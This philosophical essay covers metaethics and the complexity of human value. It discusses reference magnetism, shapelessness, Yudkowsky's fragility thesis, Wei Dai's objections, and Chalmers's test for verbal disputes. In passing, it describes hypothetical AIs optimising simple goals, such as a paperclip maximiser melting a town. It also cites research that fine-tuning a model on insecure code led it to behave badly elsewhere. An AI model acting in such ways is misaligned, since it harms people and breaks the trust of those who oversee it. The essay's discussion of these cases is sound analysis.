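In the 1980s, David Lewis proposed an answer to a puzzle about meaning. Suppose we call something "grue" if someone first observes it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green thing that anyone has ever seen is also grue. So nothing in our past use of the word "green" shows that we mean green and not grue, yet we obviously mean green. Lewis argued that this is because green is a more natural property than grue. On his view, a word refers to whatever has the best combination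 of naturalness and fit with how we use the word. Roughly, a property is more natural if we can define it more briefly in terms of the most basic properties, such as mass and charge.

Realists can apply this to Moral Twin Earth, where people's moral words track duties while ours track consequences. They could score each possible meaning of "right" by adding the number of bits needed to define the property to the number needed to list the cases where speakers apply their word wrongly. They would then assign the word the meaning with the lowest total.

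Suppose it takes 500 bits to define a property that fits our use of our moral word perfectly, and another 500-bit property fits the Twins' use of theirs. Maximising happiness takes only 50 bits to define, plus 300 to list our mistakes or 400 to list the Twins'. The totals, 350 and 450, are both below 500, so both words refer to maximising happiness, and when the two sides disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong. If maximising happiness took 250 bits to define, the totals would be 550 and 650. Each planet's word would then refer to its own property, and the two sides would no longer be talking about the same thing.

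If magnetism works as Lewis thought, a naturalist can hold that everyone's moral words are about the same thing only if some fairly simple property roughly fits how people use those words. She must also accept that people make a lot of moral mistakes. Including the Babyeaters would be harder, because an interpreter would have to count almost everything they say about children as an error.

Other versions of the theory require less simplicity. Mark van Roojen, who proposed this solution to Moral Twin Earth in 2006, suggested that which properties are natural may depend on the discipline. Biologists have good reason to group animals into species, even though a definition of "tiger" in terms of particles would be hopelessly long. Similarly, a property could be natural in ethics without having a short definition in physics. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended a related solution in 2016,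 on which moral properties are themselves among those that attract reference. A follower of Moore could agree and say that our word "good" refers to goodness itself, however complicated the list of good things is.

Richard Chappell raised a more basic objection in *Elite Normativity* (2011). He considered the view that "right" refers to the simplest natural property that makes sense of our common moral beliefs. If that property is maximising happiness, Moore's argument applies again, because someone could know this and still wonder whether maximising happiness is right. She isn't asking how to classify acts neatly, as biologists might when they wonder whether to count viruses as living things. Chappell allowed that a property's naturalness might be evidence about which acts are right, but thought it couldn't settle the question.

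*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, raises a problem like Eklund's for a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows what is right by both Earth's standard and Twin Earth's. Even if one standard were simpler, she could still ask why its simplicity should decide which to act on.

Realists may also be able to explain a shared subject without relying on simplicity. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) offers an account of why "wrong" seems to keep its reference on Moral Twin Earth that combines a theory of interpretation with assumptions about what is in fact right or reasonable. Roughly, the best interpretation of people is the one that makes most sense of what they think and do. If people on both planets use "wrong" to decide whom to blame, and only certain acts deserve blame, then both words may refer to those acts, however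 long it would take to describe them.

### Do moral categories have a natural shape?

Some philosophers think that no natural property, simple or complicated, matches a moral category. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines this view, the shapelessness thesis, as the claim that the acts a moral concept correctly applies to have nothing natural in common. For example, it can be kind to tell a friend the truth, to lie to her, to visit her or to leave her alone. Someone who didn't understand why people value kindness, and had only physical descriptions of a thousand kind acts, might not be able to tell which other acts were kind.

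In *Naturalism and Normativity*, McNaughton and Rawling compare moral categories to tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but a physicist would have no reason to group them together. We group them because of what they are for.

Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that philosophers are committed to the shapelessness thesis if they think that concepts such as "cruel" and "generous", which both describe and evaluate, can't be separated into a description and an evaluation. If "cruel" had a natural shape, a philosopher could separate the two by stating that shape and adding "and that's bad".

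Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that a word must apply to things because of what they are like. Children learn "kind" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which is hard to explain if the examples have nothing in common. A defender of shapelessness can answer that the examples have kindness in common, and that children learn to recognise it by learning why it matters.

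This answer wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky. He thinks a child recognises kindness through a physical process in her brain, and such a process has a finite description, even if it runs to billions of bits. So he can agree that kindness has no short natural definition while denying that it has none at all. The variety of kind acts supports value complexity, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that defenders of shapelessness make.

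Shapelessness also would not show that morality is special. Vayrynen (2014) argues in *Shapelessness in context* that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain it. The tin openers suggest the same thing, since physics has no word for them and nobody thinks that makes them mysterious.

If shapelessness is true, a naturalist can't use Lewis's kind of magnetism to show that everyone who says "good" is talking about the same thing, because there is no natural property for the word to refer to. McNaughton and Rawling don't need such a property, because they are realists who believe in irreducibly normative facts. They say this belief doesn't depend on whether moral categories follow a natural pattern. They could remain realists if they learned that everything good was a form of pleasure, or that good things had nothing natural in common.

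## Are human values simple after reflection?

On Yudkowsky's view, "right" stands for a list of things, and we can only find out what is on it by studying ourselves. Whether value is simple therefore depends on what humans care about, or would care about after thinking it through. Most LessWrong readers assumed that these values were complicated. In 2011, Wei Dai objected that their main argument was about the motives people have now, and that people might drop most of those motives on reflection.

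### What the complexity thesis claims

The original thesis was that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that would produce them is long. The first million digits of pi look random but have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a few lines of code can print them. By contrast, the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

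Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) restates the thesis as the claim that programmers would have to build a large amount of information about value into an AI for it to do the right thing without ever consulting or observing people again. An AI with a simple goal would do badly. An instruction like "find out what humans want and do that" might be short, but it isn't a counterexample, because the AI would get the information from humans.

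Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. In principle, a very short program might simulate the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species and pick out one that resembles us, which would make human values simple in the original sense. In the newer version, Yudkowsky also excludes such programs, because nobody could run one and because creating and discarding all those species would be monstrous.

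As an illustration, he uses the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, power, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. A thought experiment suggests that we can't shorten the list by saying, for instance, that we want freedom only because it makes us happy. A little more freedom often does make someone a little happier, but a very powerful agent that cared only about happiness could produce far more of it by making huge numbers of brains and fixing them in a state of bliss. Most of us would think such a future lacked something.

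Each value may also need a long definition. Yudkowsky imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI that can't work out each answer from the ones before it. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. It then proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. When he explains that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good.

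Yudkowsky also gives a general reason to expect that attempts to shorten the list will fail. Of all possible strings of 1,000 bytes, fewer than one in 10^24 have a description of 990 bytes or less. But the files people actually keep, such as letters and photographs, can often be compressed a lot because they contain patterns. So the argument is only as strong as our reasons for thinking that human values don't have a simple pattern. Yudkowsky's main reason comes from evolution.

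### A thousand shards of desire

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why selection didn't produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Such people would see no point in sex with a condom. They wouldn't need a separate desire to eat, because they would know that people who starve have no more children.

He answers that animals needed motives long before any of them could reason about reproduction. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store fat, survive the winter and mate in spring. It can't work this out, but it will eat the food anyway if it likes sweet things. Over millions of years, animals came to enjoy food, sex, company and exploration for their own sake. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already enjoyed. Nobody had an explicit concept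 of genetic fitness until the twentieth century.

Yudkowsky concludes that selection for reproductive success alone has left us with "a thousand shards of desire", which need not all be forms of one desire. This explains well why people have so many motives.

### Fragility and boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that a powerful mind could make the future almost worthless by human standards if it lacked just one of our important values.

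- A mind with no equivalent of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.
- A mind that cares about how love and discovery feel, but not about whether they are real, might spend eternity feeling that it had helped a friend without ever helping one.
- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

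He later illustrated the claim with numbers. If specifying worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it.

Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would not get bored the way humans do. Trying new things is useful, but he argues that its usefulness only justifies a limited amount of it. Suppose you spend a year in a town with 40 restaurants. You could try ten and then eat at the best of them every night. Most people would get tired of that restaurant even if they were sure no other was better, but a mind without our kind of boredom would not.

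### Would we keep our motives?

Dai accepted that evolution explains why our motives are complicated. But we don't value everything we have a motive to do, as Lewis's reluctant addict shows. If our real values are the ones we would endorse in reflective equilibrium, we might discard most of our present motives as mere behaviour, and the rest could be simple.

When a commenter asked whether Dai would really give up boredom, Dai thought it was at least plausible. Dai felt boredom, sometimes wished to feel it less, and saw no clear reason to turn it into a value. A future of endlessly repeated pleasure did seem unattractive to Dai, but the reason seemed to be a dislike of things that are too easy, which probably came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. Dai didn't want to base real preferences on that. After enough thought, Dai also found it unclear why anyone should keep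 their sympathy for other people.

Feeling bored is different from valuing variety. A man might gladly take a pill that stopped him getting bored in queues, and still not want to live the same evening a million times. So Dai's wish to be bored less often is weak evidence against valuing variety. The point about wanting to impress people is stronger, but it concerns where the preference came from. Our enjoyment of pleasure also evolved for reasons unrelated to whether pleasure is good. If an origin like that disqualified a motive, we might have no motives left.

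Dai also thought that we create our values from our intuitions, so we need a reason to include a motive rather than a reason to exclude it. Which of these rules we use could decide how simple our values turn out to be. Suppose Priya has 100 motives. She finds good reasons to keep five and good reasons to drop 30, but no reason either way for the other 65. She ends up with five motives if she needs a reason to include each one, and 70 if she needs a reason to exclude it.

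The commenter who had asked about boredom realised that he and Dai might end up with very different values, because he would begin by protecting himself against simplification and Dai would begin by relaxing that protection. Dai thought that people with a strong intuition that values should be simple might be right about their own values. If so, the complexity thesis would be true of some people and false of others. On Yudkowsky's view, the two groups wouldn't mean the same thing by "right" if their standards differed enough.

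Evolutionary arguments like Street's can support drastic changes to human values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that any complete plan for giving an AI our values has to deal with these arguments, since an AI that accepted them might abandon values its designers wanted it to keep.

### Reasons to expect complexity to survive

One commenter replied to Dai that very few of the value systems a mind could have are simple, and that human brains are full of accidental detail. Expecting all this detail to reduce to a short rule would be like expecting the air molecules in a room to line up in a grid in one corner. The commenter thought anyone who predicts such a reduction needs strong evidence.

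Dai answered that some of the detail is clearly irrelevant to what we value, such as how easily a particular person gets addicted to gambling. We would need a further argument to show that much of the rest is relevant. Another commenter asked why we should think simplicity is rare, since much of mathematics is simple.

The comparison with air is unfair to Dai, because nothing pushes air molecules into a grid. When salt water dries, the salt's atoms do form a grid because electrical forces pull them into place, even though almost all possible arrangements are irregular. Reflection might similarly push people who dislike arbitrary distinctions toward simpler values. Someone who cares more about suffering nearby than far away might fail to find a reason for the difference and drop it. But reflection can also make our values more complicated, as when someone who thinks we should always keep promises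 comes across cases that call for exceptions. So it is fair to ask people who expect simplicity to give a reason, which some of them can do.

Another reply was that some values give the people who hold them a reason to keep them. If a father considers whether to stop loving his daughter, he will notice that he would then do less to protect her, and because he loves her, that is a reason not to change. The desire for varied experiences may work in the same way. Someone objected that a belief can also lead people to keep it, and that this is little reason to hold it. A conspiracy theorist may treat every denial as further proof of a false theory.

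The strength of this objection depends on metaethics. A robust realist can say that the father's love, like the conspiracy theory, must be judged against something outside his head. On Yudkowsky's view, we can only test a value against the rest of our standard. If the father's love passes that test, the fact that it makes him resist giving it up doesn't count against it.

Another reply was that even utilitarianism, which seems to be one of the simplest moral theories, leaves a lot to settle. The single word "pleasure" may make it look simpler than it is.

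- If two computers run exactly the same happy experience, is that twice as good as one?
- If a program records its pleasure as a number, does storing a number ten times as large make the pleasure ten times as valuable?
- If we gradually remove an AI's memory and intelligence, when does its pleasure stop mattering?
- How should we compare two universes that each contain infinitely many happy people?

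Dai pointed out that this would show that all values are complex, not that ours are much more complex than those of a machine that only maximises pleasure. The commenter agreed, and was more confident that all values are complex than that evolution had made ours especially so. They also noted that utilitarians had worked for 60 years without producing a theory precise enough to program into an AI. Dai replied that until recently few utilitarians had a reason to try, and that science might help us identify pleasure and pain.

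A theory's length depends on how much information it takes to answer these questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers add only 20 bits, although a definition of pleasure could add far more. But even a simple theory can be fragile, because changing one bit can greatly change which futures it favors. Compare a future of 1,000 people who each have a welfare of 10 with a future of a million people who each have a welfare of 2. A utilitarian who cares about average welfare prefers the first, while one who cares about total welfare prefers the second, where the total is 2,000,000 rather than 10,000.

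### Complex values and a simple future

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Dai had separately argued that people with complex values might want a simple future. Dai imagined an alien who has all our usual values but cares far more about filling the universe with "orgasmium", which is roughly matter that does nothing but feel intense pleasure. The alien lives much as we do as long as he can't do this, but a superintelligent AI given his values would fill the universe with orgasmium.

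We may be a little like the alien, because many human desires are easy to satisfy. Few people want a thousand close friends, however rich they are. If only a few of our values can keep being satisfied further as we get more resources, those few will largely determine what we would do with a galaxy. Suppose friendship can add at most 100 points to a future, while each happy life adds one point without limit. A future with a billion happy lives but no friendship then loses only 100 of a possible 1,000,000,100 points. Dai suggested that an AI with only the values that have no such limit could give us almost everything we want.

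As Dai noted, this assumes that we add our values together. If we instead multiply the number of happy lives by a friendship score between 0 and 1, a future without friendship is worth nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use multiplication to explain how one flaw could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. In their simple model, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, and its value is the product of the scores. With five factors, the average score is 0.5 but the average value is only about 0.03, and even a future better than 99.9% of others reaches only about 0.48. The model assumes that the factors are independent. If each future got the same score on all five factors, the average value would be about 0.17.

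Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider moral views on which value grows in proportion to resources and each part of the universe contributes to the total separately. On these views, they argue, the best future would repeat one ideal arrangement of matter as many times as possible. Someone who values variety would deny that each part contributes separately, because in their view the millionth copy of a perfect evening would add less than the first. So if we still valued variety after reflection, we would have a reason to reject this simple future.

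### Could a machine learn what we can't write down?

In most examples of fragility, someone writes out a description of value and forgets something. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine that learns from examples produces much better faces, and Grace expects it would also get much closer to our values. Its mistakes might also matter less if we could correct AI systems faster than they gained influence. So our values could be both complex and learnable. Yudkowsky agreed in 2016 that an AI would have to learn them, but feared that its examples might leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes unsettled. More recent experiments give some support to the optimists. Training a language model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in many others,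 as OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains. This suggests that good behaviour in one area may also carry over to others. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this a good sign for fairly weak AIs. But they doubt that such a model has learned what goodness is, because many other things accompany goodness in most cases but not all.

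Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that if tiny differences in values are disastrous, humans should worry about each other too. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers almost worthless. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends might be little better than paperclip maximisers, unless they would change their minds on reflection. Carlsmith thinks nobody has shown that human values would converge enough to avoid this problem. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that even minor flaws are a problem in an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but that we don't need to build AIs like that.

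### What would simple values prove?

If everyone who reflected carefully decided that only pleasure matters, a realist and hedonist such as Rawlette might say they had discovered the truth. An anti-realist could instead explain the agreement by saying that human brains respond to pleasure in similar ways and that reflective people like tidy principles. Agreement from aliens like the Babyeaters would be stronger evidence for realism, because their brains differ from ours.

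The discovery could still support realism. With the chances of 30% and 10% from the earlier example, someone who is 50% confident in realism should become 75% confident on learning that value is simple. But careful human reflection would only show her what humans endorse. She would have to estimate how likely that is to match what is valuable, and how likely people would be to simplify their values even if realism were false.

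If human values turned out to be simple after reflection, Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means would still hold as well, since a short standard can be as fixed as a long one. He would only have been wrong about how much the standard contains, and so about how much information an AI needs. He admits that nobody can fully establish the complexity thesis without first settling on a metaethics.

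Realists like Ross would expect our values to stay complex after reflection. If they did, a realist who believes in a simple moral truth could say that evolution left us with confused values that even our best reflection can't correct. Yudkowsky couldn't say this, because on his view, if our values would still be complex after reflection free of mistakes and manipulation, then what is right is complex too.

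## Do the positions still differ once the disputed words are removed?

Some of Yudkowsky's readers suspected that his dispute with his critics was verbal, meaning that it arose only because they used a word differently. One thought he and the relativists accepted all the same facts and merely defined "morality" differently. Roko said much the same about weak forms of realism and anti-realism.

### Banning a word

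In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to detect verbal disputes. He starts with an example from the American philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but is never behind it. Once everyone agrees on both points, they have nothing left to argue over about the man or the squirrel.

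Chalmers's test has three steps.

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the parties still disagree about, and whose answer would help settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was about more than the word. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

People who argue about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife. But astronomers who stop using "planet" may find that they agree on everything else about Pluto.

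Chalmers also suggests splitting a disputed word in two. If one person defines freedom as doing what you want and another as being the ultimate source of your choices, they can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2. They may then find that they disagree about which kind a person needs to deserve blame. If they agree about that and everything else, one of them might still ask which kind is *really* freedom. Chalmers thinks this question is only about how people use the word, or ought to use it.

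The test has an exception. Suppose a language had only one moral word, "good". If its speakers banned that word, they couldn't state their moral disputes, but those disputes might still be about more than a word. Chalmers thinks the moral "ought" may be like this in English. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian could agree about every other feature of an act and still disagree about whether we ought to do it. He calls this a bedrock dispute, because nobody can restate it in more basic terms. When two people can't state their disagreement without the disputed word, the test alone can't show whether the dispute is bedrock or only about the word.

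LessWrong readers use a similar technique, which they call tabooing a word. In 2013, a reader named daedalus tried it on Pigliucci's complaint that Yudkowsky had simply assumed life to be better than paperclips, replacing "better" with what each man seemed to mean. On this reading, Yudkowsky meant roughly that an ideal human's ethical preferences would rank life higher, and Pigliucci meant that a moral reasoner would soundly conclude that life was "more ethically preferable". daedalus saw little disagreement left, but "ethically preferable" is so close in meaning to "better" that it should have been replaced too.

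Pigliucci answered that he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about the role of human nature. We can check this without using the word "better" by asking whether the standard we use today would still count against killing if a pill made everyone love murder. Yudkowsky says it would. If Pigliucci agrees, they differ only over whether to call human nature part of the standard. If he doesn't, he may have less reason than Yudkowsky to refuse the pill.

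### A town and a paperclip maximiser

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is about to melt down a town of 10,000 people for its iron. We ban the words "right", "should", "moral", "objective" and "real", and similar words such as "wrong", "good" and "ought". Both sides can still agree that 10,000 people will die, that most humans would try to save them, and that the maximiser knows this and doesn't care, though each side might then add something.

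- A naturalist who follows Railton says, "Nobody would choose this if they were fully informed and counted everyone's welfare equally."
- Yudkowsky says, "This does terribly by a standard that counts lives, happiness and freedom, and it would do just as badly if a pill made everyone want it."
- A relativist says, "This does badly by most humans' standards and well by the maximiser's."
- An error theorist says, "People who condemn this mean that every agent has a reason not to do it, whatever the agent wants. There are no such reasons."
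- A robust realist says, "The maximiser has a reason not to do this, whatever it wants."

The first three can accept each other's statements. Yudkowsky knows that the maximiser's standard favours melting the town, and a relativist can agree that a pill wouldn't change how the act does by our present standard. They may still disagree about how similar humans are. In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, the commenter who called Yudkowsky a relativist noted that Yudkowsky was more confident than most relativists that nearly all humans share a standard, and preferred the relativists' use of "morality" because it leaves that question open. This disagreement remains when the disputed words are removed, and psychologists could investigate it.

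The error theorist can accept the first three statements too. She disagrees with Yudkowsky about what ordinary people mean when they condemn something. Yudkowsky said in the thread that the common-sense view is simply that it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water-gourd. He thought people start talking about anything more mysterious only after a lot of bad philosophy. Who is right depends on how people use moral words, so by Chalmers's test this dispute is mostly verbal.

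The robust realist and the error theorist contradict each other, but only by using the word "reason". If we ban that word too, we could say that an agent has a reason-1 to do something if it would serve the agent's aims, and a reason-2 if our standard favours it. Everyone can agree that the maximiser has a reason-2 to spare the town and no reason-1. The robust realist says she means neither of these, but that something counts in favour of sparing the town whatever anyone's aims or standards. "Counts in favour" is just another way of saying "reason", and she thinks the idea can't be explained in more basic terms.

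An anti-realist will suspect that the realist can't state her further claim without the disputed words because there is no further fact to state. In the realist's favour, the question of what we ought to do doesn't seem pointless in the way that the question of whether Pluto is a planet does. Someone who knows all the other facts still has to decide what to do. But Gibbard's theory explains this by treating what is left to settle as a plan, so an important question can remain even if no further fact answers it.

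Strong moral realism passes the test much more easily. Its supporters predict that the maximiser will spare the town once it has learned enough science, and people can dispute that prediction without using any of the banned words.

### Who may use the word "fact"?

Roko compared the dispute between weak realists and anti-realists over the word "fact" to an example of Yudkowsky's. A factory worker sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from smooth red cubes called rubes. If she finds an odd object, she can check its colour, shape and texture and look inside it. After that there is nothing left to find out, though it may still feel as though there is a further question of whether the object is *really* a blegg.

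Roko suggested that "fact" works the same way in ethics. We can ask whether aliens would believe a moral claim, whether someone could discover it without hearing it from us, and whether Occam's razor applies to it. He thought that if a realist and an anti-realist agree on the answers, calling the claim a fact only gives it a "Grand Badge Of Authority".

Yudkowsky replied that he had a definite criterion for facts, since he thinks only physics and logic can make a claim true. His dispute with Roko over "fact" is verbal, as splitting the word into two senses shows. A fact-1 is something that independent aliens would discover and have to take into account, like the speed of light, and a fact-2 is anything that meets Yudkowsky's criterion. Roko accepts that whether something fits Yudkowsky's long list is a fact-2, and Yudkowsky accepts that it isn't a fact-1.

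Roko's claim about realists in general goes too far. Enoch needn't expect aliens to agree with us, so by Roko's standard he is a weak realist. But unlike an anti-realist, Enoch thinks the maximiser has a reason to spare the town. Roko would set this question aside because he thinks that, for practical purposes, we should argue only about the parts of our beliefs that correspond to something in the world. But if he says that nothing in the world corresponds to Enoch's belief, he has taken the anti-realist's side without showing that the dispute is empty.

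### When anti-realists talk like realists

Chalmers's test is for disagreements that may be only apparent. In 2004 the American philosopher Jamie Dreier raised the opposite problem, that people who seem to agree may not really agree.

Suppose an expressivist thinks that "Torture is wrong" expresses disapproval of torture. Minimalism about truth lets her add "and that is true" without claiming anything more. She can likewise say "It is a fact that torture is wrong" and "Torture has the property of being wrong." She can even say that torture would be wrong if everyone approved of it, because she disapproves of torture in that world too. If she follows Gibbard, she can say that everyone has a reason not to torture, and mean this as the expression of a plan that covers every position she might be in, including the torturer's.

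Philosophers who do this, chiefly Gibbard and Simon Blackburn, are known as quasi-realists. They can assert at least the first four of the six realist claims. Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism, because minimalism spreads from one word to the next until nothing a realist says distinguishes her from an anti-realist. The realist can insist that she means "true" in a stronger sense, in which moral truths correspond to something in the world. But many quasi-realists say they don't understand what that sense would be.

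Dreier proposed comparing how the two sides explain what it is to have a moral belief. In Golub's summary in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism, part 2*, realists appeal to moral facts and properties, while expressivists appeal to attitudes that are like desires. We have to mention tigers to explain what it is to believe that there is a tiger in the garden, but an expressivist can explain Ann's belief that stealing is wrong by saying that she is against stealing, without mentioning wrongness. Dreier is asking what a moral belief consists in, whereas Street asks how evolution caused people to have the moral beliefs they do.

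Simpson argues in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism* (2017) that Dreier's proposal is almost correct. In *The real and the quasi-real* (2018), Dreier gave up looking for one true way to separate quasi-realists from non-naturalist realists, and allowed that different distinctions suit different purposes.

Yudkowsky's view gets a mixed result. According to him, when Ann thinks it is wrong to steal Jane's water, she thinks the theft does badly by a list that includes Jane's health and happiness. He identifies wrongness with doing badly by that list, so he mentions wrongness when he explains her judgment, which puts him with the realists on this point. Similarly, we would have to mention remainders to explain what the woman who sorts objects by fives is judging.

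However, Golub notes that some philosophers now understand expressivism as a theory of why moral claims have the meanings they do. On Chappell's reading, Ann's word "wrong" stands for doing badly by this list rather than another because she values the things on it, which sounds much more like expressivism.

Ordinary subjectivists would also pass Dreier's test. They think that to believe stealing is wrong is to believe that you disapprove of it. Since they also think your disapproval makes stealing wrong, they explain the belief by mentioning a moral fact. The test may therefore separate subjectivists from expressivists, but it doesn't show whether moral truths are stance-independent or have authority.

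### Parfit's search for agreement

In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that naturalists and expressivists had to be mistaken, or nothing would matter, but it troubled him that philosophers he admired disagreed. In the third volume (2017), which includes replies from Railton and Gibbard, he concluded that the three of them had largely resolved their differences.

Parfit and Railton had disagreed about whether rightness is a natural property. Parfit thought it couldn't be. Railton thought it might be a single property that we can think about in both moral and scientific terms, as we can think of heat either as what melts ice or as the energy of molecules. Parfit then explained that his non-natural properties were not "ontologically weighty". When he said that some acts have the property of being wrong, he meant only that they are wrong. Railton didn't mind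 using "property" in this thin sense as long as nobody treated these properties as extra parts of the world.

Gibbard suggested that Parfit might be using "property" for what Gibbard called the concept of a property. If so, he thought, they had little left to disagree about.

Each of them conceded something.

- Parfit accepted that Gibbard's expressivism could explain at least part of much of our moral thinking. He also stopped treating Railton's and Gibbard's views as fundamentally opposed to his own.
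- Railton allowed Parfit to speak of non-natural properties in the thin sense.
- Gibbard accepted that there are irreducibly normative truths, understood as true thoughts that use normative concepts.

Neither Railton nor Gibbard had to add anything to his view of what exists to reach agreement with Parfit. According to a review of Parfit's *On What Matters, Volume III* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, their exchange did not fully resolve what moral words refer to. If Parfit's properties are only ways of thinking about things, then natural and non-natural properties differ only in how we think, and the world is as his opponents described it. Parfit also wanted Gibbard to adopt a stronger notion of truth, on which making a moral judgement involves claiming to be "getting it right". The reviewer adds that many other naturalists and expressivists still reject Parfit's position, so his agreement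 with two conciliatory colleagues is only limited evidence that the positions agree.

Most of what they settled was about the word "property", and Yudkowsky could probably accept it too, since he and Parfit both compare moral truths to mathematical ones. But Parfit also believed that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, including the man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays. Agreeing about "property" doesn't settle whether Parfit was right about that, so he and Yudkowsky would still disagree about authority.

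### When a word is worth arguing about

Some arguments about words have important consequences, even though people often assume that a merely verbal philosophical dispute should be declared over, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. In 2013, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell discussed two people who disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations in defining torture as the deliberate infliction of severe pain or suffering. The other follows a former US government definition, which required pain like that of organ failure or death.

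Two people arguing over whether an interrogation method is "torture" might agree about exactly what happens to the prisoner, and each might speak truly by their own definition. But laws forbid torture and most people are horrified by it, so the definition we adopt affects what interrogators can do. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of argument metalinguistic negotiation, because the two people are negotiating how to use a word, usually without saying so. Their real disagreement may be about how to treat prisoners. Chalmers also accepts that questions about what a word ought to mean can be substantive, even when the dispute that raised them was verbal.

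This helps explain why Bob and Sally would go on arguing about abortion even if their standards really differed. They could agree to say "wrong-Bob" and "wrong-Sally", and then neither would have to call the other's claim false. But they live under the same laws, and calling something wrong encourages people to blame those who do it and perhaps to ban it. So each wants people to use the ordinary word "wrong" according to their own standard. Using two separate terms would make the dispute clearer, but it wouldn't settle what the law should be.

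Treating an argument over a disputed word as a negotiation about how to use it doesn't settle the dispute between robust realists and Yudkowsky about authority. A robust realist would say that one side may be using the word as it ought to be used, whatever either side wants. Yudkowsky could agree that one use is better, but he would mean better by our standard.

The argument over what to call Yudkowsky's view is a similar negotiation. Neither side can settle it by looking up the correct usage, because philosophers have no agreed understanding of "realism", and so none of "anti-realism" either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the 2010 thread, komponisto told Yudkowsky that the public already had a term for his view, "moral relativism". Another commenter thought that most people take relativism to rule out moral facts that people can be wrong about, and that no short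 everyday term fits a view like Yudkowsky's.

Calling Yudkowsky a relativist could mislead people into expecting him to tolerate the Babyeaters, and calling him a realist could mislead them into expecting a clever enough AI to become good without anyone's help, as he himself once expected.

### Where the answers would matter

Changing your mind about authority, one of the six claims, may affect what you do or expect, depending on what you already care about. Suppose Nadia and Omar both give money to a children's hospital. Omar gives because he cares about the children. Nadia gives because she wants to do whatever every agent has a reason to do, and she thinks this includes helping children. If both became convinced that no reason applies to every agent, Omar would keep giving, while Nadia might stop.

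The claim that our best reflection could miss the truth might matter if people were about to fix their values permanently. Suppose they had reflected for a thousand years, without mistakes or manipulation, and all agreed. Yudkowsky would have little reason to object to fixing them. A robust realist might want to leave room for change in case their deepest premises were wrong, although she would have no better way than reflection to find out.

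The table compares the main positions. "Naturalist" means Railton's version of minimal naturalist realism, and the last column covers a change of mind about that claim alone.

| Claim | Naturalist | Robust realism | Subjectively objective view | Relativism | Error theory | Would any choice or expectation change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Some moral statements are true. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, relative to a standard | No | Not necessarily. An error theorist can still oppose torture, but may stop calling it wrong. |
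| 2. Their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. | Doubtful, since it depends partly on what informed people would want | Yes | Yes for simple cases such as killing, less clearly for others | Usually no | No, since none are true | Rarely. Someone who thinks new attitudes would make murder right has less reason to refuse the murder pill. |
| 3. The same moral truths concern every agent. | Yes | Yes | Yes, but other standards can also be used to judge everyone | No | No | Sometimes. An agent relativist may see no reason to stop the Babyeaters, but an appraiser relativist can. |
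| 4. They give every agent a reason to comply. | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes for people like Nadia, but not for people like Omar. We should expect the same behaviour from a paperclip maximiser either way. |
| 5. Sufficiently informed minds would converge on them. | Not required | Not required | No, although most humans might | Not required | No, since there are none | These positions needn't differ here. Strong moral realism would change what we expect of aliens and AI. |
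| 6. Even our best reflection could miss them. | Yes, if we lack information | Yes, even if we reason perfectly from our deepest premises | Yes, if we don't see what our premises imply | Yes, if we don't see what a standard implies | No, since there are none to miss | Possibly. It could affect whether we would ever fix our values permanently. |
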